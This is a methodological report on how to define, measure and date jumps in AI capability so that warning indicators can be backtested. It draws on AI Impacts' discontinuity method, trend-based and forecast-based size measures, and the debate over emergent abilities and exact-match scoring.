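# Defining and dating an AI capability jump for retrospective testing

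## What a test against past jumps needs to know about them

A backtest is a test of an indicator or forecasting rule on past events whose outcomes are already known. The word comes from finance, where analysts run a trading strategy on old prices to see what it would have earned. In work on artificial intelligence (AI), a backtest may test a warning indicator, a quantity people watch in the hope that it will move before AI systems suddenly become much more capable. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate trends. The report, which language models largely drafted under the direction of human researchers, suggests tracking measures such as how long a task AI agents can complete on their own and how much help AI researchers say they get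 from AI.

To test whether such an indicator would have given any warning of past jumps in AI capability, someone first has to compile a list of those jumps, with a size and a date for each. Nobody kept a record of them, whereas a trader testing an indicator can easily use the prices that the exchange recorded every day. The indicator's score then depends on the compiled list to an uncomfortable degree.

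In rough outline, an indicator's alarm is a hit if an event on the list follows within a set period, and the days between them are its lead time. An event with no alarm before it is a miss, and an alarm with no event after it is a false alarm. Removing an event from the list therefore turns the hit before it into a false alarm. If the event's date is moved two months earlier, an alarm that came six weeks before it now comes too late. The sizes of the events also matter, because an indicator that catches five small jumps but misses the one large jump has not done well.

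Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, ran this kind of test on small language models, including thirty that were identical except for their random starting point. The event was the training step at which each model learned to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A particular internal circuit formed beforehand and gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss (the model's error on its training data) ranked the thirty runs just as well, but its median lead was only 50 steps. So a definition that put the event 50 steps earlier would eliminate the loss rule's median lead but shorten the circuit's by only about 5%.

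Howe also had to redefine the event. It was originally the point at which a run reached half of its own highest score, but an outlier late in one training run changed that maximum, and so changed the date of an event long past. Howe then used a fixed score that a model had to reach at two consecutive measurements. This is a single-author preprint about toy models, so it is better evidence about how to score forecasts than about whether anyone can forecast frontier AI.

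### Five invented scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. A metric is a number that people track over time, such as the percentage of tasks a model solves. Suppose the best scores on a 100-task benchmark each January from 2021 to 2025 were 20, 24, 28, 32 and 48.

These five numbers form a record series, which lists the best score so far in order of date. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, write it as x\*ₙ = max{x₁, …, xₙ}, where xₙ is the result of the n-th attempt. A model that scored 25 in June 2023 would not appear in the series, since another had already reached 28. Yin and Wang count attempts, while a backtest needs calendar dates, but the idea is the same. They followed records in nine fields, including 385 AI tasks, and found long stretches without any record and then several in quick succession. Records are common,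 so a new one is not enough to establish a jump.

Identifying a jump requires an expected score. From 2021 to 2024, the record rose by 4 points a year. This is the prior rate, the speed of progress before the event, excluding the event itself. Extending the trend by a year gives an expected score of 36 for January 2025. The actual score was 48, which is 12 points higher. An episode is a past event that the chosen rule counts as a capability jump. If the rule requires a score at least 10 points above trend, January 2025 is an episode.

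If the 2025 model solved the same 48 tasks but its predecessors had instead scored 4, 15, 26 and 37, there would be no jump. The prior rate would be 11 points a year, and that trend leads to 48. Examining the model alone can't reveal a jump, because a jump depends on how a new score compares with what the earlier scores led one to expect.

Even the 48 is not entirely reliable. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a benchmark result is "not an intrinsic property of a model", since it also depends on the test version, prompting, computing budget, scoring procedure and date.

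### What an event rule has to settle

An event rule is the written definition of which events count as episodes. It involves four choices, and the invented series shows that each can matter.

The test needs a measure of a jump's size and a minimum size for a jump to count. The 2025 score is 12 points above trend, so it meets a minimum of 10 points but not one of 15. Size can also be measured as a ratio to the previous record, which is 1.5 for the 2025 score. AI Impacts, a research group that collected historical jumps in technology, converts gains into years of progress at the old rate.

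The metric is a separate choice, and it matters because the same technology can show a jump on one metric and not on another. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but finds no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness.

Fitting the prior trend to all five scores, including the suspected jump, is a mistake because the jump raises the trend it is measured against. The rate becomes 7 points a year, the expected score for 2025 rises to 39, and the excess shrinks to 9 points, just under the threshold of 10. The earliest scores have no usable prior trend. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* excludes any point with fewer than two earlier ones, which leaves three of the five scores as candidates.

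Finally, the test needs a date for the jump. Suppose the 2025 model finished training in October 2024 and its developer announced the score on 15 January 2025. An alarm on 1 November 2024 would have 75 days of lead if the jump is dated to the announcement, but none if it is dated to the end of training.

Electronic components provide a complete example, with far richer data than AI has. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, tracked properties such as memory speed through 1.74 million product records. They define the frontier as the best top-percentile value of any year so far. An advance is a rise in the frontier of more than 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale (roughly 1.26-fold) from one usable year to the next, and a run of consecutive advance years counts as one episode. This rule gives 63 episodes across 29 hand-selected capabilities. Raising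 the threshold to 0.40 (about 2.5-fold) leaves 18.

Their rule does not compare gains with a prior trend. In the scores 20, 24, 28, 32, 48, it finds one episode, in 2025, as the trend rule did. In the steady series 4, 15, 26, 37, 48, it finds a four-year episode, because each score is at least 1.29 times the one before, whereas the trend rule found none. Neither answer is wrong, since a researcher who cares about large gains may want the fixed threshold, and one who cares about departures from the expected path will want the trend rule.

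M'Hamdi and Jeong then ran the backtest on 204 capabilities. They trained one forecasting model on the frontier's own history and another on that history plus twenty indicators drawn from the surrounding products, always using earlier years to predict a later one. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. Over 19 test years, they lowered the chance that a model ranks a random advance above a random non-advance by an average of 0.042. In 2009, when the test sample held only four advances, that chance was 0.539 without the extra indicators and 0.283 with them. Excluding that year, the average loss is about 0.030. The full panel had 270 advances, but a list of AI jumps will probably be closer in length to the 2009 sample.

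### Why the rule should come before the indicator

Suppose a history contains four gains of 14, 12, 9 and 6 points above trend, and the indicator gave an alarm before the gains of 14, 12 and 6. With a threshold of 10 points, there are two episodes, and the indicator caught both but gave one false alarm. With a threshold of 5, there are four episodes, and the indicator caught three with no false alarms. A researcher who has already seen the alarms can choose the threshold that makes the result look better.

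The problem grows quickly with more choices. Three thresholds, four metrics, three stretches of earlier data for the trend and three kinds of date make 108 event rules. Suppose a worthless indicator has a 5% chance of looking impressive under any one rule. If the rules were independent, it would have a 99.6% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁸) of looking impressive under at least one. The rules overlap heavily, but even if they amount to only ten independent tries, the chance is still 40%.

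Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), in *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*, list 34 choices open to psychology researchers and warn that using them opportunistically produces more false positives and may inflate effect sizes. According to *Assessment of Evidential Value Requires More than a Single Data Point*, many ways of analysing data are defensible, and the problem starts when the decisions depend on the data. *Comparing dream to reality* notes that looking at the data can steer the analysis even when researchers don't intend to fish for a result.

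The usual remedy is preregistration, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes as a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before data collection. Howe could do this properly by freezing the forecasting rule, training ten new models of a different width, and scoring once. All ten events fell inside the predicted intervals. But nobody can rerun the history of AI to get new events, and anyone who writes an event rule today remembers which releases attracted attention. The best available substitute is to write the rule, apply it mechanically to the whole period, and freeze the resulting list before opening the indicator's data.

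*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that preregistration, which here would mean fixing the rule before seeing the alarms, is not necessary for valid statistical inference. That seems right when a researcher reports the indicator's score under all 108 rules, because nothing is hidden, whether the rules or the alarms came first. But if the researcher picks one rule after looking at the alarms and presents it as if it were the only one, a reader cannot correct for that choice.

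A list compiled for another purpose poses a related problem. AI Impacts searched for technologies that seemed likely to contain jumps, and found 88 discontinuities of more than ten years, from 63 distinct events. The group says the frequencies are at most a loose upper bound. Selecting technologies this way suited its own question, but a backtest also needs years without jumps, because false alarms can only occur in those years. It also has to count events and metrics separately, so that one lucky alarm before an invention that caused jumps in three metrics does not count as three hits.

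### Three things people call a jump

In the invented series, a jump is a gain above trend over calendar time. A backtest of a warning indicator needs this definition because a warning has to come before the jump.

Machine-learning researchers often mean a different kind of jump, which they call emergence, where an ability seems absent in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. Emergence is measured against model size, and dates need not be involved. A laboratory might train five models of increasing size in the same month and see scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 45. If a rival's model had already scored 44, the record series would rise by only one point. Howe's events are measured in the training steps of a single model, so a lead of 975 steps cannot be converted into months of notice about the field.

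"Jump" can also mean a result that surprises forecasters. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes several cases in which experts underestimated AI. In one, professional forecasters in mid-2021 expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Whether a result is a surprise depends on who made the forecast. Someone who had predicted 50 for January 2025 in the invented series would not be surprised by a 48, even though it is 12 points above trend. In the steady series, a forecaster who had predicted 40 would be surprised by a higher score that was exactly on trend.

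Sometimes a result both misses a forecast and departs from the past trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can manage without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its authors had made a median prediction that this length could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026 they estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was probably at 15 to 40 minutes. Because the prediction drew on past data, the miss probably reflects a departure from trend, though Astra came close to exhausting the test and the authors call their estimate rough.

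### Two metrics with a long enough history

A single benchmark often saturates too soon to show both a trend and a break in it. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Two measures stay useful for longer. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number for general capability, which is meaningful only relative to other models' numbers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the evaluation organisation METR, explains the other measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

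A model's estimated time horizon and the trend across models can both change when the test tasks change. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for the much later GPT-5 rose by 55%. The horizon's doubling time, counted from 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. The models were the same, but anyone measuring jumps against the trend now had to compare them with a steeper line.

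## Measuring size in years of earlier progress

A gain of five points on the ECI can't be compared directly with a doubling of the time horizon, because index points don't convert into hours. AI Impacts had the same problem with bridges, explosives and superconductors, and dealt with it by converting every gain into years. It calculates how long the gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, then subtracts the time that actually passed. The difference is the number of years ahead of trend.

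### From a gain to a number of years

AI Impacts goes through a record series one point at a time. It requires two earlier records for each point, and usually leaves out a point if its value is too ambiguous or if earlier records are probably missing. The group does not count two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, among its jumps, although they look more than a thousand years ahead in cotton ginned per worker per day. The data on early gins is so poor that other machines may have come in between.

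For each remaining point, a researcher chooses a shape for the earlier trend, normally either a straight line (the same gain every year) or an exponential curve (the same percentage growth every year). The researcher usually treats a trend that does not curve upwards as straight, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. The group generally does not look for a better-fitting curve.

The prior rate is the average speed between two endpoints, namely the first record in the chosen stretch and the last record before the event. Call these records y₀ and y₁, and their dates t₀ and t₁. On a straight line the prior rate is

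r = (y₁ − y₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

and for a new record y₂ at date t₂,

years ahead of trend = (y₂ − y₁) / r − (t₂ − t₁).

In an example from AI Impacts, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the prior rate, and it took 5 years, so the development is 95 years ahead of trend. When the trend is linear, dividing the distance above trend by the prior rate gives the same result. The trend would have reached 610 by now, so the new record is 190 units above it, and 190 divided by 2 is 95.

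Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are a real example. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose from 4.2 kelvin in 1911 to 35 kelvin in 1986, or about 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, a compound called YBa₂Cu₃O₇ raised the record to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. Subtracting the one year that had passed gives the 140-year jump that AI Impacts reports.

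If the trend is exponential, the calculation uses the logarithms of the scores. The prior growth rate is g = ln(y₁/y₀) / (t₁ − t₀), and the jump is ln(y₂/y₁) / g − (t₂ − t₁) years ahead. For example, the altitude record rose from 85 kilometres in 1942 to about 1,340 kilometres in 1957, so g is about 0.185 a year. Later in 1957, pellets shot into space were 864,000 kilometres away after a day of travel, about 645 times the old record. That jump was ln(645) / 0.185 = 35 years ahead of the trend.

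Because elapsed time is subtracted, a sudden gain after a long stall can count as a jump of size zero. Suppose a metric rises by 2 units a year, then stands still for 100 years, then gains 200 units in a day. Those 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and subtracting the 100 years that have passed leaves zero. AI Impacts says explicitly that such a case does not count as a discontinuity. Its method compares the new record with where the old trend would have been by then, and this gain only brings the metric back to that trend.

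This is reasonable if the question is how far technology strays from extrapolation. It is less clearly right for testing a warning indicator, since people who had lived through the century without progress would have found the change on that last day abrupt. The result of zero also depends on using the rate from before the stall. If the metric had risen from 400 to 600 in the century before it stopped, the average over both centuries is 1 unit a year, and the same 200 units count as 100 years ahead.

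### The bars and the counts

AI Impacts reports jumps of more than ten years. It classes jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and jumps of at least 100 years as large.

A researcher then judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend, and the jumps that did are the robust discontinuities. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a departure from the best-guess trend is less surprising when the earlier data are noisy, short, sparse or inconsistent, so a jump has to be larger to stand out from an ambiguous trend. The data on the number of books produced in Western Europe have one point every 50 or 100 years and contain four jumps of more than 100 years. Grace judged none of them robust, because a noisy series with points a century apart will sometimes be a century ahead of the best guess.

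The group looked at 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps from 63 events. Of these jumps, 39 were large, 20 were robust and 14 were both. The 14 large robust jumps came from only ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several trends. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of them (in three ways of listing tall structures), and the steamship Great Eastern and the first non-stop transatlantic flight account for two each. Grace prefers to count events, because anyone can raise the number of jumps by defining more similar trends.

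These results depend heavily on one person's reading of the graphs to judge which jumps were robust. Of the 63 events, ten produced a large robust jump, five produced a moderate one, and 48 produced no robust jump. Grace expects that errors remain in the data, but would be surprised if more checking added or removed more than three of the ten large robust events.

These counts don't give the normal frequency of jumps, or show how many to expect in a decade of AI benchmarks. AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, gathered from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty, personal contacts and an image search for abrupt graphs. When it described its methods, it had yet to start or finish investigating about fifty of them. It found a large robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32%), which is at most a loose upper bound, given how it chose them. It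 also searched some trends only over limited periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would make the share too low. The kind of metric matters too, as 16 trends in product features, such as ship size, accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps.

### Slow trends, noisy scores and short histories

The formula divides by the prior rate of progress, so it gives very large values when that rate is close to zero. In 1803 a balloon reached 7,280 metres, when the record had been 4,000 metres since 1784. AI Impacts puts it 1,693 years ahead of trend. The pellets of 1957, which got more than 860,000 kilometres further than anything before them, are only 35 years ahead. The balloon's figure is so large because the altitude record had taken almost two thousand years to climb from about 200 metres to 4,000, an average of less than 2 metres a year. Part of the difference comes from using a linear trend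 for the balloon and an exponential one for the pellets, but the balloon would still be about 377 years ahead of an exponential trend.

The robustness judgement resolves this case, since AI Impacts lists the pellets as robust and the balloon as not robust. A mechanical rule would be safer in a backtest. One option is to calculate a size only if the record moved by more than its margin of error during the baseline window, the stretch of earlier data used to calculate the prior rate.

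A new AI benchmark can start with a prior rate of progress of zero. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a set of programming competition problems, and the best model solved 0% of the hard ones without external tools. If the record stays at zero for a while, the first model to solve one hard problem is infinitely far ahead of trend.

Errors in the scores are a more common problem. Epoch AI's table of ECI scores lists GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, at 140.85, with what appears to be a range from 136.04 to 146.03. An error of five points equals four months of progress if the index is rising by 15 points a year, but a full year if it is rising by 5. The same score error therefore produces a larger error in time when the trend is slow, which is also when small gains look large.

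An error in the last record before the event affects the measured size of the jump most. Suppose the record on a slow benchmark stood at 20, 24, 24, 30 and 32 in five successive Januaries, and a model then scored 44 in the sixth. The prior rate is 3 points a year, so the gain of 12 points equals 4 years of earlier progress. Subtracting the year that passed puts the model 3 years ahead. If the 44 is wrong by 2 points either way, the true size is between 2.3 and 3.7 years. If the 32 is wrong by 2 points, the true size is between 1.9 and 4.6 years, because the 32 is used to calculate both the gain and the rate. AI Impacts records the highest value it is confident of, so it enters a figure between 10 and 12 as 10. This is sensible for old sources, but it tends to make the next jump look larger.

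The number of releases also affects the result. Suppose the developer of the model that scored 44 had released an intermediate version six months earlier that scored 38. The intermediate version would be 1.5 years ahead of trend. The final version would be 1 year ahead, because it would be measured from 38 and against a rate that had risen to 4 points a year. With a bar of two years, the single release counts as an episode but neither of the two smaller ones does, although the benchmark reaches the same score on the same day. A rule for AI probably needs to add up gains that fall within a few months of each other.

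Thresholds of 10 and 100 years suit ships and bridges, whose records go back centuries, but almost no AI advance would meet them. If the best score on a benchmark rises from 0% to 20% in its first two years, the remaining 80 points equal eight years of progress at that rate, so even a model that solved every task the next day would miss the ten-year threshold. The time horizon has no upper limit, but at METR's doubling time of 131 days, ten years of progress is about 28 doublings. A model would have to go overnight from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take 28,000 years without a break. Neither chess programs nor the image-recognition system AlexNet produced a ten-year jump in AI Impacts' data.

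The threshold for AI therefore has to be set in months. With the same doubling time, a model six months ahead of trend has a time horizon 2.6 times as long as expected, a large but conceivable difference. A much lower threshold, such as three months, would be within the margin of error, which is four months for GPT-5 nano.

Another option is to divide the years ahead by the length of the baseline window, which avoids choosing between months and centuries. If the trend is a straight line, this equals the distance above trend divided by the total progress made during the window. The ratio is 140/75, or about 1.9, for the 1987 superconductor and 3/4, or 0.75, for the model on the slow benchmark. However, a researcher can raise the ratio by choosing a shorter window with the same rate of progress.

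### Other ways to size the same jump

The second benchmark in this example is a fast one. Its record stood at 4, 17, 18, 37 and 44 in the same five Januaries, a prior rate of 10 points a year, before a model scored 72 in the sixth. In both series, the line through the first and fifth records is also the line of best fit to all five, so every measure can start from the same expected scores, 35 on the slow benchmark and 54 on the fast one. A hypothetical panel of experts had forecast 36 and 70 respectively.

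| Measure | Slow benchmark (44) | Fast benchmark (72) |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead of trend | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Points above trend | 9 | 18 |
| Factor over expected score | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Standard errors above trend | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Breakthroughness of the series | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Points above forecast | 8 | 2 |

The fast benchmark had the larger jump when measured in points or as a factor, and the slow one had the larger jump on the other four measures. A rule that keeps only the largest event would therefore keep a different event depending on the measure. The order also depends on how much the benchmarks differ in speed and noise, so the measures will not always divide this way.

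Points above trend are y₂ − ŷ, where ŷ is the expected score. This measure is the easiest to explain, and it doesn't become huge when the prior rate is near zero. But it can't be compared across metrics, since 9 points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than 18 on another.

The ratio y₂/ŷ compares the observed score with the expected score. It can be compared across measures with different units, and it suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as the time horizon. If the trend is exponential, dividing the logarithm of this ratio by the prior growth rate g gives the number of years ahead of the trend. For percentage scores, the ratio exaggerates jumps when the expected score is low. Scoring 3% when 1% was expected gives a ratio of 3, while scoring 80% when 40% was expected gives a ratio of 2.

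The assumed shape of the trend can change how many years ahead a model is, even when the scores stay the same. If the researcher treats both benchmarks as exponential, the model on the slow one is 1.7 years ahead instead of 3.0. The model on the fast one is about two months behind trend, because exponential growth from 4 to 44 in four years gives an expected score of about 80.

A standard error of prediction expresses how far a new point would typically fall from the line, given the scatter of the earlier points and the distance of the extrapolation. For a straight line through n earlier points,

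SE = s × √(1 + 1/n + (t₂ − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where t̄ is the average date of the earlier points and s is the typical distance of those points from the line (the square root of their summed squared distances divided by n − 2). The size of the jump is (y₂ − ŷ) / SE. On the slow benchmark the standard error is 2.05 points, and on the fast one 6.15, because its earlier scores were three times as scattered. With five earlier points, a 95% prediction interval reaches 3.18 standard errors either side of the line. The score of 44 falls outside its interval and the 72 falls inside, so the jump that is twice as large in points could plausibly be noise.

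This does roughly what the robustness judgement does, but by formula. But it gives an infinite size for the five invented scores from the start of this report, 20, 24, 28, 32 and 48, because the scores before the jump have no scatter and the standard error is zero. With only three earlier points, the 95% interval stretches to 12.7 standard errors, and almost no jump would count. With the two that AI Impacts requires, a line fits perfectly, leaving no scatter to estimate. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of records because they never fall. So the numbers are useful for ranking jumps and filtering out doubtful ones, but nobody should read them as exact probabilities.

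Breakthroughness comes from research on emergence. Srivastava and colleagues introduced it with BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, to pick out tasks on which performance improves suddenly with model size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formula as

B = I / √median((yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

where the yᵢ are scores in order of model size and I is the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest comes first. A companion measure, linearity, has the mean in place of the median. One big step hardly affects the median but raises the mean a lot, so a curve that is flat apart from one leap has high breakthroughness and low linearity.

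A researcher can also apply the formula to a record series, using dates in place of model sizes. On the slow benchmark the yearly changes are 4, 0, 6, 2 and 12. The median change is 4 and the total rise is 24, so the breakthroughness is 6.0. On the fast benchmark the median is 13 and the rise is 68, which gives 5.2. A straight series with five equal steps gets exactly 5, so neither series is far from straight by this measure. The value for a straight series grows with the number of steps, so a long series with no jump can score higher than a short one with a jump.

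A worse defect for dating jumps is that breakthroughness describes a whole series rather than an event. When scores never fall, the order of the changes doesn't affect it. If the 12-point gain on the slow benchmark had come in the first year, the breakthroughness would still be 6.0. The formula also divides by zero if more than half the changes are zero, as in a series of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 45.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a task's breakthroughness can be partly due to luck. They trained small models of various sizes to count and to add, with 250 random starting points at each size for counting and 200 for adding. They drew a separate curve across model sizes for each starting point. With the same data and training settings, some curves had a sharp leap and others rose almost steadily. Researchers who train one model per size see only one of these curves, which is a reason to be cautious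 about calling a task emergent. This matters less for a record series, which lists what developers achieved, including any lucky results.

The measures also disagree about real events. In 1858 the first transatlantic telegraph cable raised the average speed of a 140-character message across the ocean from 14 knots, by ship, to about 455 knots. In 1866 a new cable raised it to about 35,400. The 1866 cable made a far larger gain in knots and also a larger proportional gain, 78-fold compared with 32-fold. Yet AI Impacts puts the 1858 cable 2,085 years ahead of trend and the 1866 cable only 1,335, because the earlier rate of progress was different. Ships had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year, but including the 1858 cable in the trend raised the rate to about 26 knots a year by 1866. The 1858 cable worked for only about a month. If it had never carried a message, and the ships' rate had continued,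 the same calculation would put the 1866 cable more than 160,000 years ahead.

For a list of AI jumps, the best approach is probably to measure size in months ahead of trend and also require a minimum distance from the trend in standard errors. Months allow comparisons between metrics, and the standard-error minimum excludes leads that only reflect a noisy trend. Requiring a minimum amount of movement in the baseline window would deal with rates near zero. With minimums of six months and 3.18 standard errors, the model on the slow benchmark would pass, and the one on the fast benchmark would fail despite being 1.8 years ahead.

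### Measuring the gap from a forecast

All the measures so far, except the one in the last row of the table, are based on earlier scores. The size of a jump can also be defined as the result minus experts' recorded forecast.

A jump's size in years of earlier progress may not match how much it surprised experts, as happened with superconductors. According to Grace, physicists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. The material that reached 35 kelvin in 1986 was therefore a shock and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of a trend based on rather few data points. The next year, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ was 140 years ahead of the trend, but physicists already knew that the supposed limit was wrong. No panel recorded a forecast for either material, so one can only guess which would have had the larger gap between forecast and result.

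There are some recorded forecasts for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025 that asked for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. That was 19 points above the median forecast for 2026 and more than four years ahead of the forecast date for that score. Comparing a result with a forecast gives a usable size even when the prior rate of progress is zero and so can't be used to convert the gap into years.

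The 19-point gap is based on only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, according to a reader's comment under the post. The forecast of 14% corresponds to solving about two. If the 15 problems were a random sample of hard problems, a score of 33% would have a standard error of 12 points, so the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. The reader added that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that scores on later problem sets may be lower, since the problems keep changing. It still concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and it had earlier found that experts' and superforecasters' predictions were too low on three other benchmarks. The direction of the surprise is therefore believable, but a list of events should include its size only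 with a wide margin of error.

Large gains can also be expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the year's results with forecasts from 421 people. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 2% to 40.7%, close to the median forecast of 40%. On Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions, it rose from 35% to 82%, 20 points above the forecast. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, it rose from 55% to 80.9%, 7 points below the forecast. The score rose by many more points on FrontierMath than on SWE-bench Verified, but a rule based on forecasts would count neither as a positive jump.

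Some people in the survey may have been predicting a rise in the FrontierMath record from 2%, and others a rise from 24%. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the record to 24%, but the survey's organisers didn't update their reference scores until several weeks after they published the survey. An event rule that uses forecasts has to state when each forecast was made and what the forecasters knew, or the measured "surprise" will include progress that predates the forecast.

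A definition that relies on forecasts also has to state who made them. Half of the respondents in the survey that Epoch AI analysed expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. A more sceptical panel might well have forecast a FrontierMath score far below 40%, and the same result would then have counted as one of the year's jumps.

The main obstacle to a backtest is that suitable forecasts are scarce. They cover a few benchmarks over a few recent years, and nobody can collect an honest forecast for 2019 now that the results are known. Another problem arises if the indicator under test also measures expert opinion. When experts failed to expect an advance, the indicator would give no warning and the advance would count as a jump. The indicator would then seem to miss every event on the list because of how the list was made.

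## When all-or-nothing scoring creates a jump

Many benchmarks give credit only when an answer or task is completely right. Such a score, called a thresholded metric, can make steady improvement look like a jump. One example is exact-match accuracy, the share of a model's answers that match the correct answer completely. The sizes in the previous section don't account for this effect.

Language models write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. Suppose a correct answer is L tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, regardless of how it did on the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p × p × … × p, so

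exact-match accuracy ≈ p^L,

while the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). The table shows both scores for ten-token answers when p rises by 0.15 every year.

| Year | p | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 3 | 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

In the fourth year, the number of wrong tokens falls by 1.5, as it did every year before, so the fourth model is exactly on trend by that measure. But accuracy rises from 11% to 60%. Accuracy had been gaining 5.3 points a year on a straight-line trend, so this 49-point gain equals 9.2 years of earlier progress and puts the model 8.2 years ahead of trend.

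The difference arises because an answer with one mistake scores the same as an answer with five. One extra percentage point of p adds L × p^(L−1) points of accuracy, which is 0.02 points when p is 0.50 and 6.3 points when p is 0.95. Most of the improvement in p therefore happens before accuracy rises much.

An exponential trend would remove this particular jump. Accuracy had been growing about tenfold a year, so the fourth model would be roughly three months behind trend. But that calculation depends on the first year's accuracy of 0.1%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with that accuracy has a 91% chance of getting nothing right, and a growth rate can't be calculated from a starting score of zero.

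### When mistakes are not independent

The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. In practice, errors are probably concentrated in answers where the model has misinterpreted the question or used the wrong method.

Suppose a model gets every token right on half the questions and 60% of the tokens right on the other half. Its average p is 0.80, as in the third year of the table, but its accuracy is 50% rather than 11%. If it then gets 90% of the tokens right on the harder half, its average p rises to 0.95 and its accuracy to 67%. The average number of wrong tokens per answer still falls from 2 to 0.5, but accuracy rises by only 17 points instead of 49.

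Mistakes can also be spread so evenly across answers that the jump is larger than the formula predicts. A model that gets the same digit wrong in every ten-digit answer has a p of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0%, although the formula predicts 35%. Once the model learns that digit, its accuracy rises to 100%.

An average p of 0.80 is compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 80%, and an average p of 0.95 with any accuracy from 50% to 95%. So a researcher can't reliably calculate one score from the other and has to measure both.

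### GPT-3's arithmetic, scored twice

This effect is central to a dispute about whether abilities really emerge abruptly in larger models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. One was a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication with two- and three-digit numbers. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and performance rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

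They noted that scoring might be part of the explanation, because exact match on long answers may hide a build-up of small improvements. They therefore also measured LaMDA's loss on the correct answer for six BIG-bench tasks. This loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and it was already falling at model sizes where the usual scores were close to chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score could create the jump by itself. They supposed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. This gives

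p = exp(−(N/c)^α) and accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α).

If α is −0.5, for instance, p rises from 0.80 to 0.95 when a model becomes 19 times larger. On the logarithmic axis that researchers usually use for size, a longer answer moves the whole accuracy curve towards larger models without making it steeper. The shift is a factor of 100 for ten tokens compared with one. The small models a researcher has tested may then all lie on the flat part near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens aren't really independent, but their formula produces curves that look much like the published ones.

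Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance rose abruptly on answers of four or five digits. The researchers also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the correct answer. By that score, the models improved smoothly with size. However, four sizes are not many for judging how smooth a curve is, especially when the largest model is 26 times the size of the next largest.

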